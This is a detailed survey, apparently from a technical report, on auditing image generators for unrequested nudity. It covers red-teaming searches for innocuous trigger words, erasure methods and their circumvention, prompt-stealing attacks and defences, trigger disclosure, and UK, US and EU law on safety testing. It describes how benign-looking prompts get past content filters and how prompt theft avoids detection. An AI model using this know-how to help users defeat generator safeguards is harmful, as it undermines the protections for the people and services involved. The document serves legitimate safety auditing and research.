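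The nearest counterpart is *ART* (2024), an automatic red-teaming method, which deliberately looks for a model's failures. It searches for harmless prompts that give ordinary users unsafe images, and sexual content is one of its seven categories. A language model rewrites a starting prompt, such as one about a cat, to fit the chosen category, and the generator makes a picture. A vision-language model then suggests changes, the language model rewrites the prompt again, and the cycle repeats. Finally, separate detectors check that the prompt is safe and the picture is not. The paper reports success rates of 56% to 63% on three open generators.

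This method resembles PRISM but targets a category instead of an image, so it is an attribute search rather than inversion. One weakness is that it treats a prompt as safe if three text detectors don't recognise it as unsafe. The training examples came from searching the Lexica website for 81 harmful keywords and removing the prompts those detectors caught. Suggestive wording that they missed would remain, and the language model could learn to write it.

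*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives an example of a search for sexual images on FLUX that begins with a simple drawing of two people embracing. The published revisions soon add requests for provocative clothing and erotic poses, although the paper describes them as superficially benign. If the model returns a sexual picture for such a prompt, it is responding to a request, even if the prompt contains no banned word.

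*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found a more ambiguous case through manual inspection, in which users asked for clothes but also mentioned an artist or comic known for erotic work. In its example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew nude women, version 2.1 added clothes that left sensitive areas uncovered, and SDXL produced safe images. The mentions are not sexual words, but they refer to sexual material, so the nudity is less surprising than it would be after an unrelated place name.

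### What an explicit-content audit would need to measure

An adapted version of Bias-Guided Prompt Search would need a classifier that recognises explicit content inside the generator. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes the general design, in which a small classifier takes the predicted noise, or an estimate of the finished latent, as input and stops the generation if it detects unsafe content. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 92.45% with predicted noise over seven categories of unsafe content. This suggests that a suitable classifier is feasible, but the tests used prompts that ask for unsafe content, openly or in disguise, and unrequested nudity might produce a different signal.

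That accuracy may also be too low for rare events. If 1% of the pictures from neutral prompts were explicit and the classifier had the same error rate on explicit and non-explicit pictures, it would flag about 84 of 1,000 pictures, and only nine of them would be explicit. A search guided by the classifier could mostly find prompts that cause false alarms.

Ten random starts per candidate would probably be too few. Nearly every picture of a person gives some indication of gender, but a word that leads to nudity 9% of the time has about a 39% chance of producing no nude pictures in ten attempts. A classifier that gives graded estimates would lose less information than a count of nude pictures, but using 100 starts would still raise the time per prompt from 2.4 to about 24 minutes.

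The audit would also need control prompts that produce people about as often as the prompts under test. In one test by Plitsis and colleagues, neutral prompts about a person with an object gave 10% men and no women, so the classifier apparently identified no gender in the other 90% of pictures. After the search for male bias, the figures were 54% men and 26% women. Much of the rise in men may reflect more recognisable people, since the share of men among the classified pictures fell. An explicit-content search could likewise raise the rate of nudity just by turning empty landscapes into pictures of people.

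Finally, the prompts need a stricter test of neutrality than a list of forbidden words. People who haven't seen the pictures could judge whether each prompt asks for nudity, sexual behaviour or revealing clothes. The audit would then run a forward test on the accepted prompts, and it should report how many the judges rejected. If they rejected 94%, as happened with PEZ's prompts for male faces, the search would mostly have found ways of asking for explicit content.

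## Removing an explicit association

Suppose a forward test has confirmed that "lagoon" raises the rate of explicit images. To repair this, a developer can change the training data, the text encoder, the denoising network or the generation process, or put a filter around the model. Most published methods aim more broadly at concept erasure, which changes a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, such as nudity. Complete erasure of nudity would also end the effect of "lagoon", but the model could then no longer draw a nude for an art student or an unclothed patient for a medical textbook. Repairing the association only requires lowering the rate for "lagoon" to that of a comparable word.

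### Cleaning the training data

The LAION audits suggest starting by filtering the training data, which requires the original training set and enough computing power to retrain the model. According to *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, filtering often shrinks the training set and lowers image quality without removing all harmful output. F-Lite's developers trained it only on images labelled safe, but it still produced some nudity.

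Filtering the generator's training data may also miss the source of the association. Stable Diffusion 1 uses a text encoder that OpenAI had already trained on other data, so links inside that encoder would remain. And when OpenAI filtered the training data for its own generator, the generator showed even fewer women as chief executives.

A narrower edit would remove only the explicit images whose captions mention lagoons, or add the word "nude" to those captions. With the added word, the network could learn to associate bare skin with "nude" instead of "lagoon". Either change would keep more of the data but still require retraining.

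### Retraining the text encoder

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, changed only the text encoder and left the rest of the generator as it was. TEA stands for Text Encoder Alignment. The method makes the encoded form of a prompt about nudity resemble that of a similar prompt without nudity:

1. A language model writes 50 prompts that describe nudity. For each, it writes five "anchor" prompts that keep the setting and the person but leave out the nudity, which gives 250 pairs.
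2. The text encoder turns both prompts of a pair into token vectors.
3. A small network called the discriminator learns to tell which vectors come from the prompts about nudity.
4. The encoder changes so that the discriminator mistakes these vectors for anchor vectors.
5. The discriminator and the encoder keep taking turns, for two passes through the pairs.

The encoder could fool the discriminator by making every prompt look the same, so its loss has another term:

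$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the discriminator misclassifies its input. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$ is the average cosine distance between the anchor vectors from the new encoder and those from the original one, so it penalises changes in how the encoder represents harmless prompts.

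A theoretical result explains why this should work. Let $R_c$ be the share of explicit images from prompts about nudity and $R_a$ the share from anchor prompts. Then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest gap any classifier of a suitable kind can find between the two groups of encoded prompts. If 1% of anchor images are explicit, and no classifier picks out the prompts about nudity more than 10 percentage points more often than the anchors, then at most 11% of the images from prompts about nudity can be explicit. The limit holds on average for prompts like those in the two groups. It gives no guarantee for "lagoon", which looks harmless and would not be in either.

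Farashah and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three sets of prompts designed to get past safeguards. NudeNet flagged images for 92.58% of these prompts before the repair and 1.14% after. On ordinary COCO captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, fell from 31.45 to 30.72. Doubling the weight of the preservation term recovered some of that loss but raised the share of successful attacks to 4.96%.

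The method has to adjust every token because the encoder's attention spreads information about nudity from the words that name it to the surrounding words. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that name nudity, attacks succeeded 11.76% of the time.

The effect was weaker on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where attack success still fell from 42.79% to 7.49%. Using the retrained encoders in FLUX.1-dev, without further training, lowered the rate from 66.24% to 24.51%. Some of the remaining cases were false alarms in which NudeNet flagged clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. On one of the prompt sets, NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images from unmodified FLUX, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess safety, rated only 11.50% as sexual or nude.

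All these prompts ask for nudity in some form. A test on 4,703 prompts that real users wrote without intending them as attacks is closer to the problem of associations. In this test, TEA removed more than 99% of NudeNet's detections. But many of the prompts may still hint at sexual content, and the test did not compare suspicious words with control words.

If the denoising network itself learned to connect "lagoon" with nudity, the encoded word may appear harmless, in which case TEA would not change it. A developer could train TEA on prompts about lagoons, with prompts about beaches as anchors, but that could remove the nudity by making the model draw a beach whenever someone asks for a lagoon.

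### Changing the image-generating network

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* introduced Human Feedback Inversion in 2024. The method starts from images instead of words, which suits a developer who can recognise the unwanted images but cannot say exactly which prompts produce them.

For nudity, five people gave 650 yes-or-no judgments on 450 generated images within three hours. A small reward model trained on these judgments scores each image from its CLIP vector. The method then takes the 50 highest-scoring images and learns a soft token $v^*$ that would make the generator produce them. This is a form of prompt inversion without projection to real words, so a developer cannot tell from $v^*$ which words the model associates with nudity.

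The next stage trains the denoising network to ignore this token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, v^*) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The first term is the network's noise estimate with the soft token. The second is its estimate without a prompt, which training treats as a fixed target. Once the two agree, the token no longer steers the picture towards nudity. A slowly updated copy of the network generates the noisy pictures $x_t$, so they still show any nudity that training has not yet removed. Training changes only the cross-attention layers, but the developer still needs access to the network's weights.

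The evaluation comes unusually close to measuring an association because it used 5,000 images generated from a short prompt template that named one of 50 countries and did not mention nudity.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flagged as unsafe | Exposed body parts detected | FID on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.18% | 32.14% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the word "nudity" | 2.78% | 0.60% | 17.4 |
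| Fine-tuned with the learned token | 0.28% | 0.32% | 17.0 |

FID rose only slightly, so ordinary image quality fell little. Fine-tuning with the plain word achieved most of the reduction. When the token was learned from random generated images, without human judgments, the share of images flagged as unsafe was 1.74 percentage points higher than when human judgments were used.

The learned token did not help every method. Adding it to Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers images during generation, lowered the share of images flagged as unsafe from 58.08% to 42.98% but raised the share with exposed body parts from 9.84% to 15.58%. Whether a repair appears to work can therefore depend on what the detector counts.

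For "lagoon", a developer could learn the token from the explicit images the word produces. PH2P's negative-image variant also moves the prompt away from an unwanted image, but it doesn't change the model's association.

### Steering the generation process

Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, left all the weights alone and corrected the picture as it formed. At every denoising step, the sampler already estimates what the finished picture will look like. Their method decodes this estimate $\hat{x}_0$ into pixels and uses CLIP to compare it with unwanted concepts such as "nudity" or "violence". If the similarity $h$ reaches a threshold $\eta$, the method changes the estimate so as to lower it:

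$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 - \gamma\,\nabla \log h(\hat{x}_0) \quad \text{if } h(\hat{x}_0) \ge \eta$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The experiments used a threshold of 0.23, below which sampling continues as usual. This protects harmless pictures. With several concepts, the method moves the picture away from the concept it matches best.

On prompts likely to lead to sexual, violent or harassing images, the share of pictures in which NudeNet found exposed body parts fell from 15.93% to 5.26%. ESD, which fine-tunes the denoising network, did slightly better at 3.98%. Picture quality was measured with a program that predicts how attractive people find a picture. Its average score fell from 5.08 to 5.00 for COCO captions, and fell more, from 5.34 to 4.55, for prompts designed to produce unsafe images.

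A version that used the concepts from Stable Diffusion's safety filter reduced nudity, but a broader classifier flagged 35.9% of its images as inappropriate, compared with 30.8% for the unmodified model. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest that poorer image quality may have made some of the images look disturbing.

This method can respond to nudity whatever word caused it, so it could work on "lagoon" even if no developer had found that word. But it relies on CLIP's associations, so it might change harmless pictures, such as the photograph of a famous woman that Kazemi and colleagues found close to explicit words. It also has to run every time, and a knowledgeable user with their own copy of the model can switch it off.

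*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead compares the encoded prompt with typical examples of the unwanted concept, and steers generation away from the closest example if the similarity is high enough. An innocent prompt that leads to nudity only because of the denoising network would probably not trigger this steering.

### Strength, quality and time

Farashah and colleagues compared several repairs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same attack prompts and COCO captions for all of them.

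| Method | Part it changes | Successful attacks | CLIP score | Time to prepare | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | None | 92.6% | 31.45 | None | 1× |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.1% | 30.72 | 5 seconds | 1× |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.4% | 29.17 | 15 hours | 1× |
| GLoCE | Modules added to the denoising network | 3.1% | 30.16 | 2 minutes | 1.2× |
| ESD | Denoising network | 32.6% | 30.55 | 42 minutes | 1× |
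| UCE | Cross-attention weights | 43.4% | 31.28 | 2 seconds | 1× |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Generation process | 82.3% | 30.01 | None | 1.5× |

Farashah and colleagues argue that changes to the text encoder resist attacks better. The table partly supports this, but GLoCE resists them almost as well without changing the encoder, and Safe-CLIP, which retrains the encoder, still let through 56% of the attacks. Resistance to attacks matters less when the association is accidental. UCE had little effect on ordinary pictures and might be enough if the only aim is to weaken the effect of one word.

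### Filtering prompts and images

A filter leaves the generator and its associations unchanged, so it doesn't affect the quality of the pictures it lets through, but it blocks some harmless requests. Wang and colleagues say that most companies prefer detection to changing the model, because changes can reduce image quality. Their prompt detector, AEIOU, needs access to the text encoder but works before generation begins, while an image filter needs only the finished picture.

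AEIOU rarely flagged harmless captions, but Wang and colleagues had removed every caption with a sensitive word from that test set. The result therefore does not show how often the detector would refuse a request for an anatomical drawing or a classical nude.

A prompt filter is a poor remedy for an unexpected association. A filter that blocks only requests for nudity misses "lagoon", and blocking "lagoon" stops users from generating any pictures of lagoons. An image filter catches the explicit results but makes the service worse for some subjects than for others. Ghosh and Caliskan, for example, got black squares when they requested images of Latin American women.

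### When a concept is really gone

After an erasure, a prompt for the concept usually produces a coherent picture of something else. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out that this is weak evidence that the concept is gone, since a diffusion model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. They distinguish between destroying the model's ability to draw the concept and only redirecting the prompts that usually lead to it. TEA seems to redirect prompts, because it leaves the denoising network unchanged.

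Tests have recovered supposedly erased content from many models. Lu and colleagues therefore propose several criteria for erasure. The model should not generate the concept when prompted for it directly, given other inputs or visual context, or when the sampling changes. It should still generate unrelated concepts correctly. They also track what the model generates instead as the erasure gets stronger. If the concept is disappearing, they expect the model to settle on a similar one, whereas redirection should produce more varied images.

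They applied these tests to seven methods, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. Every method looked successful with ordinary requests, as a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4% of the pictures. The methods differed widely on the other tests. The two that resisted recovery of the erased concept best overall also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in only about 52% of their pictures. The figure was 75% for UCE, which was much easier to circumvent. Lu and colleagues did not test nudity, so the size of this trade-off may differ for explicit content.

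*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) also judges a repair by whether it removes the concept, preserves other knowledge and resists recovery. How much each criterion matters depends on the repair's purpose. Redirecting the word "lagoon" would solve the problem for someone who types it to get a landscape, but it would not stop a person who wants explicit images and is willing to look for another prompt.

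### Repeating the audit with new prompts

A repair that works on the prompts used to make it can fail on others. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticises erasure methods for depending on particular prompts, so that a differently worded request can bring the concept back. *A Concept is More Than a Word* tries to avoid this by training on the concept in many contexts. It generates several images for each candidate prompt from different random starts, and keeps the prompt only if the images consistently show the concept.

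This is a particular problem for learned associations because many erasure methods start from explicit words such as "nudity", while an association produces nudity from a word that nobody thought to include. The developer should repeat the forward test for "lagoon" with new sentences, new random starts and a detector that was not used in the repair. They should also rerun the inversion searches on explicit pictures, since other words may still have the same effect.

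The second audit needs enough images to rule out even a low rate of explicit ones. If none of 200 new "lagoon" images is explicit, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, higher than the 1% for "meadow" in the earlier example. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 images, none of them explicit.

The developer should also check what the pictures now show. When Farashah and colleagues erased the faces of celebrities, some methods seemed to succeed partly because they produced pictures with no face. With ESD, a detector found a face in only 66% to 74% of the images, compared with at least 96.8% for TEA. Similarly, a repaired model might stop producing nudity in lagoons because it has stopped drawing people there.

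### Removing too much

Erasing one concept can leave closely related ones intact or damage others. In an example from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), a model could still draw a red car after "car" was erased, and erasing "red car" also affected pictures of a red bus. According to *Beyond Text Prompts*, methods that learn from images may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. For nudity, these could include swimmers, dancers and marble statues.

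Many methods map the unwanted concept to a fixed target, such as an empty prompt. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that using the same target for every concept works poorly, because it ignores how erasing one concept affects the others. They got better results by choosing a target for each concept.

Human Feedback Inversion measured over-removal in art. When the researchers removed one painter's style using only his name, 25.5% of the requested paintings looked like photographs, compared with 2.9% in the original model. Along with the painter's style, the model had lost part of its general ability to produce paintings. When the researchers instead used a token based on people's judgments, the share was 5.1%. If nudity were over-removed, a request for a life drawing might produce a clothed figure or only a head.

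After the association is removed, a request for a diagram of a breast examination might produce a fully clothed woman. The usual quality tests would probably miss this. The evaluations of TEA, Human Feedback Inversion and classifier-steered sampling all measured ordinary quality on COCO captions, which rarely call for bare skin, so a model unable to draw any patient's chest could still score almost as well.

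Pictures of women need a separate check, because women appear in most of TEA's training prompts about nudity. A developer could generate pictures of nursing mothers, and of swimmers, athletes and office workers of both sexes, before and after the repair, using the same random seeds. People who don't know which version made each picture could record whether it shows the person, fits the prompt, and has clothing that makes sense. If women disappear from pictures made after the repair, or wear heavy coats at the beach while men still wear swimming trunks, the repair has introduced a new bias.

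## Misuse of prompt recovery and the rules for testing

An audit of a generator produces a list of triggers, which are words that lead to explicit images nobody asked for. The list would be just as useful to someone who wants explicit images from a service that forbids them. People can also use prompt recovery to copy prompts that others sell. Auditors also have a legal problem, because some of the images a test might produce are illegal to make or possess.

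### Why auditors and abusers want the same words

Auditors and abusers can use the same search to find harmless-looking text that makes a model produce nudity. Auditors want the text so that developers can break the connection, while abusers want it because a filter would refuse a direct request. Wen and colleagues reported in 2023 that optimised prompts could defeat filters based on banned words, and concluded that filters should examine the meaning of a prompt or the image itself.

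Abusers need much less evidence than auditors do. To confirm the effect of "lagoon", the auditor in the earlier example needed 200 images for that word and 200 for a control word. An abuser needs only one usable image, which takes about 11 attempts on average if 9% of images are usable and about 100 if 1% are. A word whose effect is too weak for an auditor to confirm may still be useful to an abuser who is willing to make many attempts.

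An auditor also has to find every trigger, while an abuser needs just one. Suppose a model has 20 triggers and any search has an 80% chance of finding each of them. The auditor finds 16 on average, the developer repairs them, and four remain. An abuser who then runs an independent search has a $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%, chance of finding at least one of those four. The real figure is probably lower, because a word that one search misses is often hard for another to find. Still, a developer who repairs only the words on an auditor's list should expect others to find more. An image filter is a useful backup because it works regardless of the prompt.

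### Prompts for sale

Some people write prompts for a living and sell them on marketplaces such as PromptBase. A customer buys the prompt behind a sample picture and changes its subject to make other pictures in the same style. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, estimated that PromptBase's top 50 sellers sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for a total of $186,525, or roughly four dollars each. Sellers have to show sample pictures to attract customers, and someone can use prompt inversion to try to recover a prompt from its picture alone, without buying it.

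Shen and colleagues collected 61,467 prompts and their pictures from the Lexica website. On average, the subject took up only 24% of a prompt's text. The rest was modifiers, which are phrases for style, medium or quality, and a typical prompt had 11 of them. A caption mainly describes the subject, so it leaves out most of the prompt a customer pays for. The researchers trained their method, PromptStealer, to recover both the subject and the modifiers.

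| Method | Similarity of wording | Overlap in modifiers | Similarity of images | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Captioner trained further on Lexica | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 3.20 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| PromptStealer | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 4.45 |

The overlap is the number of modifiers the two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The human ratings cover only ten target pictures, with two raters for each.

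These results may overstate how well PromptStealer works. Shen and colleagues built the collection by searching Lexica with 5,000 prompts and saving the 50 most similar results for each, then used 80% of the collection for training and the rest for testing. They removed exact duplicates, but unless they also kept similar prompts in the same split, the training set would have contained near copies of many test prompts.

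Their test on ten prompts from real marketplaces avoids most of this problem. The overlap in modifiers fell to 0.22, so two prompts with 11 modifiers each would share only four. Pictures made from the recovered prompts still had a similarity of 0.83 to the originals and a human rating of 4.05. The captioner trained on Lexica also reached 0.83, but people rated its pictures lower, at 3.35. A thief could therefore get a similar picture without paying but would usually not recover the seller's exact prompt.

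PromptStealer was trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion. In a few tests on images from Midjourney and DALL-E 2, it recovered some style words but could not accurately identify the artists named in the prompts.

### Prometheus and PromptMiner

Two methods from 2025 need no such training on images paired with their prompts. In August, Zhao, Wang and colleagues presented Prometheus in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and tested it on prompts sold for Midjourney, Leonardo.ai and DALL-E. It scored 0.912 for image similarity and 0.814 for prompt similarity, up to 0.142 and 0.200 more than earlier methods. The researchers also report a 25% improvement in the rate of successful thefts.

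Prometheus checks its guessed prompts with an open model on the thief's computer. The commercial service that made the picture receives no requests during the search, so it can't detect the theft by watching for unusual use.

Li, Zhang and colleagues followed in November 2025 with *PROMPTMINER*. They report a CLIP similarity of up to 0.958 between pictures and a text similarity of up to 0.751. They tested PromptMiner on four open generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On pictures from unknown generators, its CLIP similarity was 7.5% higher than the strongest competitor's.

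The scores of 0.80, 0.912 and 0.958 do not establish steady progress from PromptStealer to PromptMiner, because the last is a best case and the papers used different pictures and generators.

### Who loses from prompt theft

Sellers lose income when customers copy a prompt instead of buying it, and a thief can sell the copy elsewhere. Shen and colleagues worry most about scale, because an automatic method could copy thousands of prompts and supply a rival marketplace. Zhao and colleagues add that some prompts contain confidential information, although a picture reveals only part of its prompt.

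It is not clear that prompt theft breaks the law, despite its name. The marketplaces' terms state that prompts belong to the people who wrote them, and Shen and colleagues argue that stealing one infringes intellectual property. But a marketplace's terms bind only its users, and copyright protects a text from copying. Someone who gets four of a prompt's 11 modifiers right without having seen the text has arguably written a different prompt.

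Many of these prompts also depend on other people's work. Artists' names make up about 14% of the modifiers in the average prompt from Lexica, and one illustrator's name appears more than 11,500 times in the collection. That illustrator might well think the sellers took from artists before anyone took prompts from the sellers.

### Defences that were tried

Shen and colleagues also designed a defence, PromptShield, which makes small changes to the sample picture to stop PromptStealer from recognising the artists in the prompt. The researchers describe these changes as imperceptible. With the defence, the overlap in artists' names fell from 0.49 to 0.06, and people's ratings of how similar the thief's pictures were to the originals fell from 4.45 to 1.85.

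However, the overlap in all modifiers rose from 0.43 to 0.74. Shen and colleagues explain that PromptStealer predicts the other modifiers better once the artists are gone. PromptShield's design probably contributes to this, because it alters the picture to match the prompt's true modifiers without the artists. A seller who uses PromptShield to hide the artists therefore exposes much of the rest of the prompt.

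PromptShield also requires access to the thief's model, which a seller won't normally have. When the researchers designed the changes to the images to fool CLIP Interrogator instead, those changes had little effect on PromptStealer. A thief can weaken the defence by training on protected pictures.

PromptBase responded to the research by giving sellers a tool that adds watermarks to their sample pictures. According to Zhao and colleagues, Prometheus withstands text watermarks, random noise, a puzzle effect and a defence adapted to their method. Li and colleagues found that random noise, altered patches and text watermarks had only a marginal effect on PromptMiner. Both groups tested their own methods against defences they had chosen themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

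Most such defences seem likely to fail, though, because a sample picture has to show customers the style they would be buying, and a program can analyse whatever customers can see. Sellers could at least show fewer samples, since the similarity of PromptStealer's wording to the original prompt rose from 0.70 to 0.77 when it had several pictures from that prompt.

### Tracing where an image came from

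Li and colleagues argue that prompt recovery also has legitimate uses, such as tracing the data behind an image, finding out which model made it, and checking watermarks.

An investigator who recovers a prompt with each of several generators and picks the one that reproduces the picture best may identify the wrong model. A search can adapt the prompt to whichever generator it uses, as PromptEvolver may have done with FLUX.2, even if that generator did not make the picture. PromptMiner also succeeded with pictures from unknown generators, which suggests that a good reproduction is weak evidence of which model made a picture.

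The idea could still work if the generator that made a picture reproduced it noticeably better than the others did. Testing this would require pictures of known origin from several generators, and a prompt search on every generator for every picture.

### Whether to publish a trigger

Publishing a trigger lets other researchers check the finding and warns people who use the model, but it also saves abusers the work of finding the trigger themselves. Whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends on the model.

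There are good reasons to publish triggers for open models fairly soon. An abuser can turn off an open model's external filters and ask for what they want, which often worked in the tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. A word that produces nudity 9% of the time is therefore of little use to them. It matters much more to a company that uses the model in a children's drawing app, and the company can act only if it knows about the word. Waiting for the developer to fix the model also protects fewer users than it would with a closed model, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

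A commercial service is different because its filter usually blocks direct requests. A trigger that gets past the filter may be useful to an abuser, and the company can repair every copy of the model at once. It therefore makes sense for auditors to tell the company first and publish after the repair, with a deadline so that the company cannot delay indefinitely.

If developers have erased explicit content from an open model, a trigger that brings it back defeats the repair, but an abuser gains little if the original version is still available. For example, TEA can make one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 safer by retraining its text encoder, but it doesn't change other copies.

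Triggers for images of child abuse are an exception. Auditors should not publish them for any model, because the possible harm is severe and few people need to know them. The same applies to triggers that sexualise a particular person. Kazemi and colleagues published lists of explicit words that lie close to famous people's names in CLIP. Their main comparison, between CLIP models trained on different data, needs only the averages for men and women. They could have given the names to CLIP's developers and to other researchers on request.

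The studies of prompt theft did more to inform the people affected. Shen and colleagues told Lexica and the marketplaces PromptBase and PromptSea about their findings, but they also released their code and promised to share their data. Zhao and colleagues got consent from the sellers and platforms beforehand and promised to send them the results and possible defences, but also released their code. Informing a marketplace helps only if it can act on the information, and the watermarks PromptBase introduced did not stop Prometheus.

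Keeping details secret also causes problems. The concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety checker are hidden, but researchers have published examples of them anyway, and everyone who relies on the checker still has trouble finding out what it was meant to catch.

An auditor could publish the method, the control words, the number of images and the measured rates, but give the trigger itself only to the developer and to researchers who want to repeat the test. To prove that the word was not chosen afterwards, the auditor could publish a cryptographic hash, a code that anyone can compute from a text but can't directly turn back into it. The auditor would need to add a long random string to the word before computing the hash, because CLIP's vocabulary is so small that a computer could otherwise hash every token in an instant and find the match.

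### Authorised testers in the UK

The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (November 2025) explained why the UK wanted to change its law on testing. Companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI model could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or intimate images of people without their consent. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

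Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The power covers tests of whether a technology "may be used to create, or facilitate the creation of, prohibited material", and investigations into whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. A forward test of a suspicious word could qualify, since it shows whether the model produces such material when the prompt contains that word.

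Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply, including those involving indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating a purported intimate image of an adult.

Under section 111, even a well-intentioned tester has no protection without both regulations and an individual authorisation. Parliament has to approve a draft of the regulations, because they create a defence to serious crimes, but it does not vote on each authorisation. The regulations may set conditions and fees for authorisations, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw them, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

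The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The Act refers only to "persons" whom the Secretary of State authorises, a term broad enough to include a university research group.

When ministers announced the plan, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the aim was to let testers assess models before their release. Sections 111 and 112 allow such tests but do not require them. Some campaigners argued at the time of the announcement that the government needed to do more.

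The Act also creates an offence that could affect auditors. Section 72 makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. None of these sections was in force in late August 2026.

A general image generator with an unwanted association was probably not "made or adapted" for this purpose. But a "thing" can also be "information in electronic form", so a court might count a list of prompts that produce abuse images as one. The Act provides a defence for people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but defendants have to prove it, and it applies only to this offence. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can use the testing power to let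 relevant organisations possess such generators for an appropriate purpose.

The offences listed in section 112 don't include privately generating an ordinary nude picture of an adult who doesn't exist, so an auditor testing "lagoon" normally wouldn't need this defence. Testing famous people's names in a generator is riskier because it could create a purported intimate image of a real adult. This is another reason to use occupations and places when checking whether CLIP's associations carry over to a generator.

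### The United States and the European Union

US federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Possessing one is a crime under section 2252A of Title 18 of the US Code. That section includes a defence for people who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else.

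This might help someone who finds an illegal image by accident, but it doesn't suit a planned test. An auditor who generates hundreds of pictures could exceed the limit within minutes, and could not ask a colleague to check what the classifier had flagged. A workable safe harbour for testers would have to cover more images and allow a second person to review them.

In the EU, a ban on AI systems for intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. It gives developers a stronger reason to find out what their models can produce. But the ban does not authorize testing, and each member state's criminal law still determines whether a tester may make or possess an illegal image.

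### Testing without making or keeping illegal images

Deleting an illegal image immediately may not be enough, because in the UK it can be a crime to make one as well as to keep it. Someone who deliberately searches for such images would also struggle to argue that the result was unexpected. Auditors without authorisation therefore need tests that don't produce these images.

An auditor can do much of the work in the text encoder, using a method like AEIOU to score thousands of words for their closeness to sexual prompts without generating a picture. If the training data are available, the auditor can also count how often each word appears with images that a classifier has already labelled as explicit. Working with the stored labels is safer than downloading the images, since LAION-5B contained images of child sexual abuse.

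Stopping the generator early also helps, because classifiers can often recognise unsafe content from the noise estimates or a half-finished latent. The auditor can then record the score and discard the data without decoding a picture. Saving the latent would defeat the purpose, because anyone with the decoder could turn it into an image. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* introduces orders to delete intimate images, and for those orders it defines an image to include data "capable of conversion into a photograph, film or image". Other laws may use different definitions, but auditors would be unwise to assume that a latent is not an image.

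Records need the same caution, because a prompt, a random seed and the model's version and settings are usually enough to reproduce a picture. For a sensitive word, the auditor can keep the number of images, the number flagged and the classifier's threshold, and delete the seeds. Other researchers can still repeat the test with new seeds, which gives better evidence than reproducing the same images.

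The auditor still needs some images, because classifiers make mistakes and people have to check their results. For these, the auditor should use only prompts that specify adults and contain no real people's names and no words that suggest children or teenagers. Specifying adults may weaken or change an association, so the result applies only to such prompts. If an image still seems to show a child, the auditor should stop the test and get legal advice, and should not generate more images to see how often it happens.

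Prompt inversion needs a target image, which must also be legal. An auditor can use licensed pictures of consenting adults, or avoid target images by searching with a classifier, as Plitsis and colleagues did for gender.

Auditors can also generate fewer explicit images by using a sequential test, which checks the results as they arrive instead of always making 200 images. Suppose the control rate is known to be 1% and the auditor wants to detect words with a rate of 9%. Each flagged image multiplies the evidence for the higher rate by $0.09/0.01 = 9$, and each clean image multiplies it by $0.91/0.99 \approx 0.92$. The auditor stops when the product is large enough to confirm the association or small enough to reject it.

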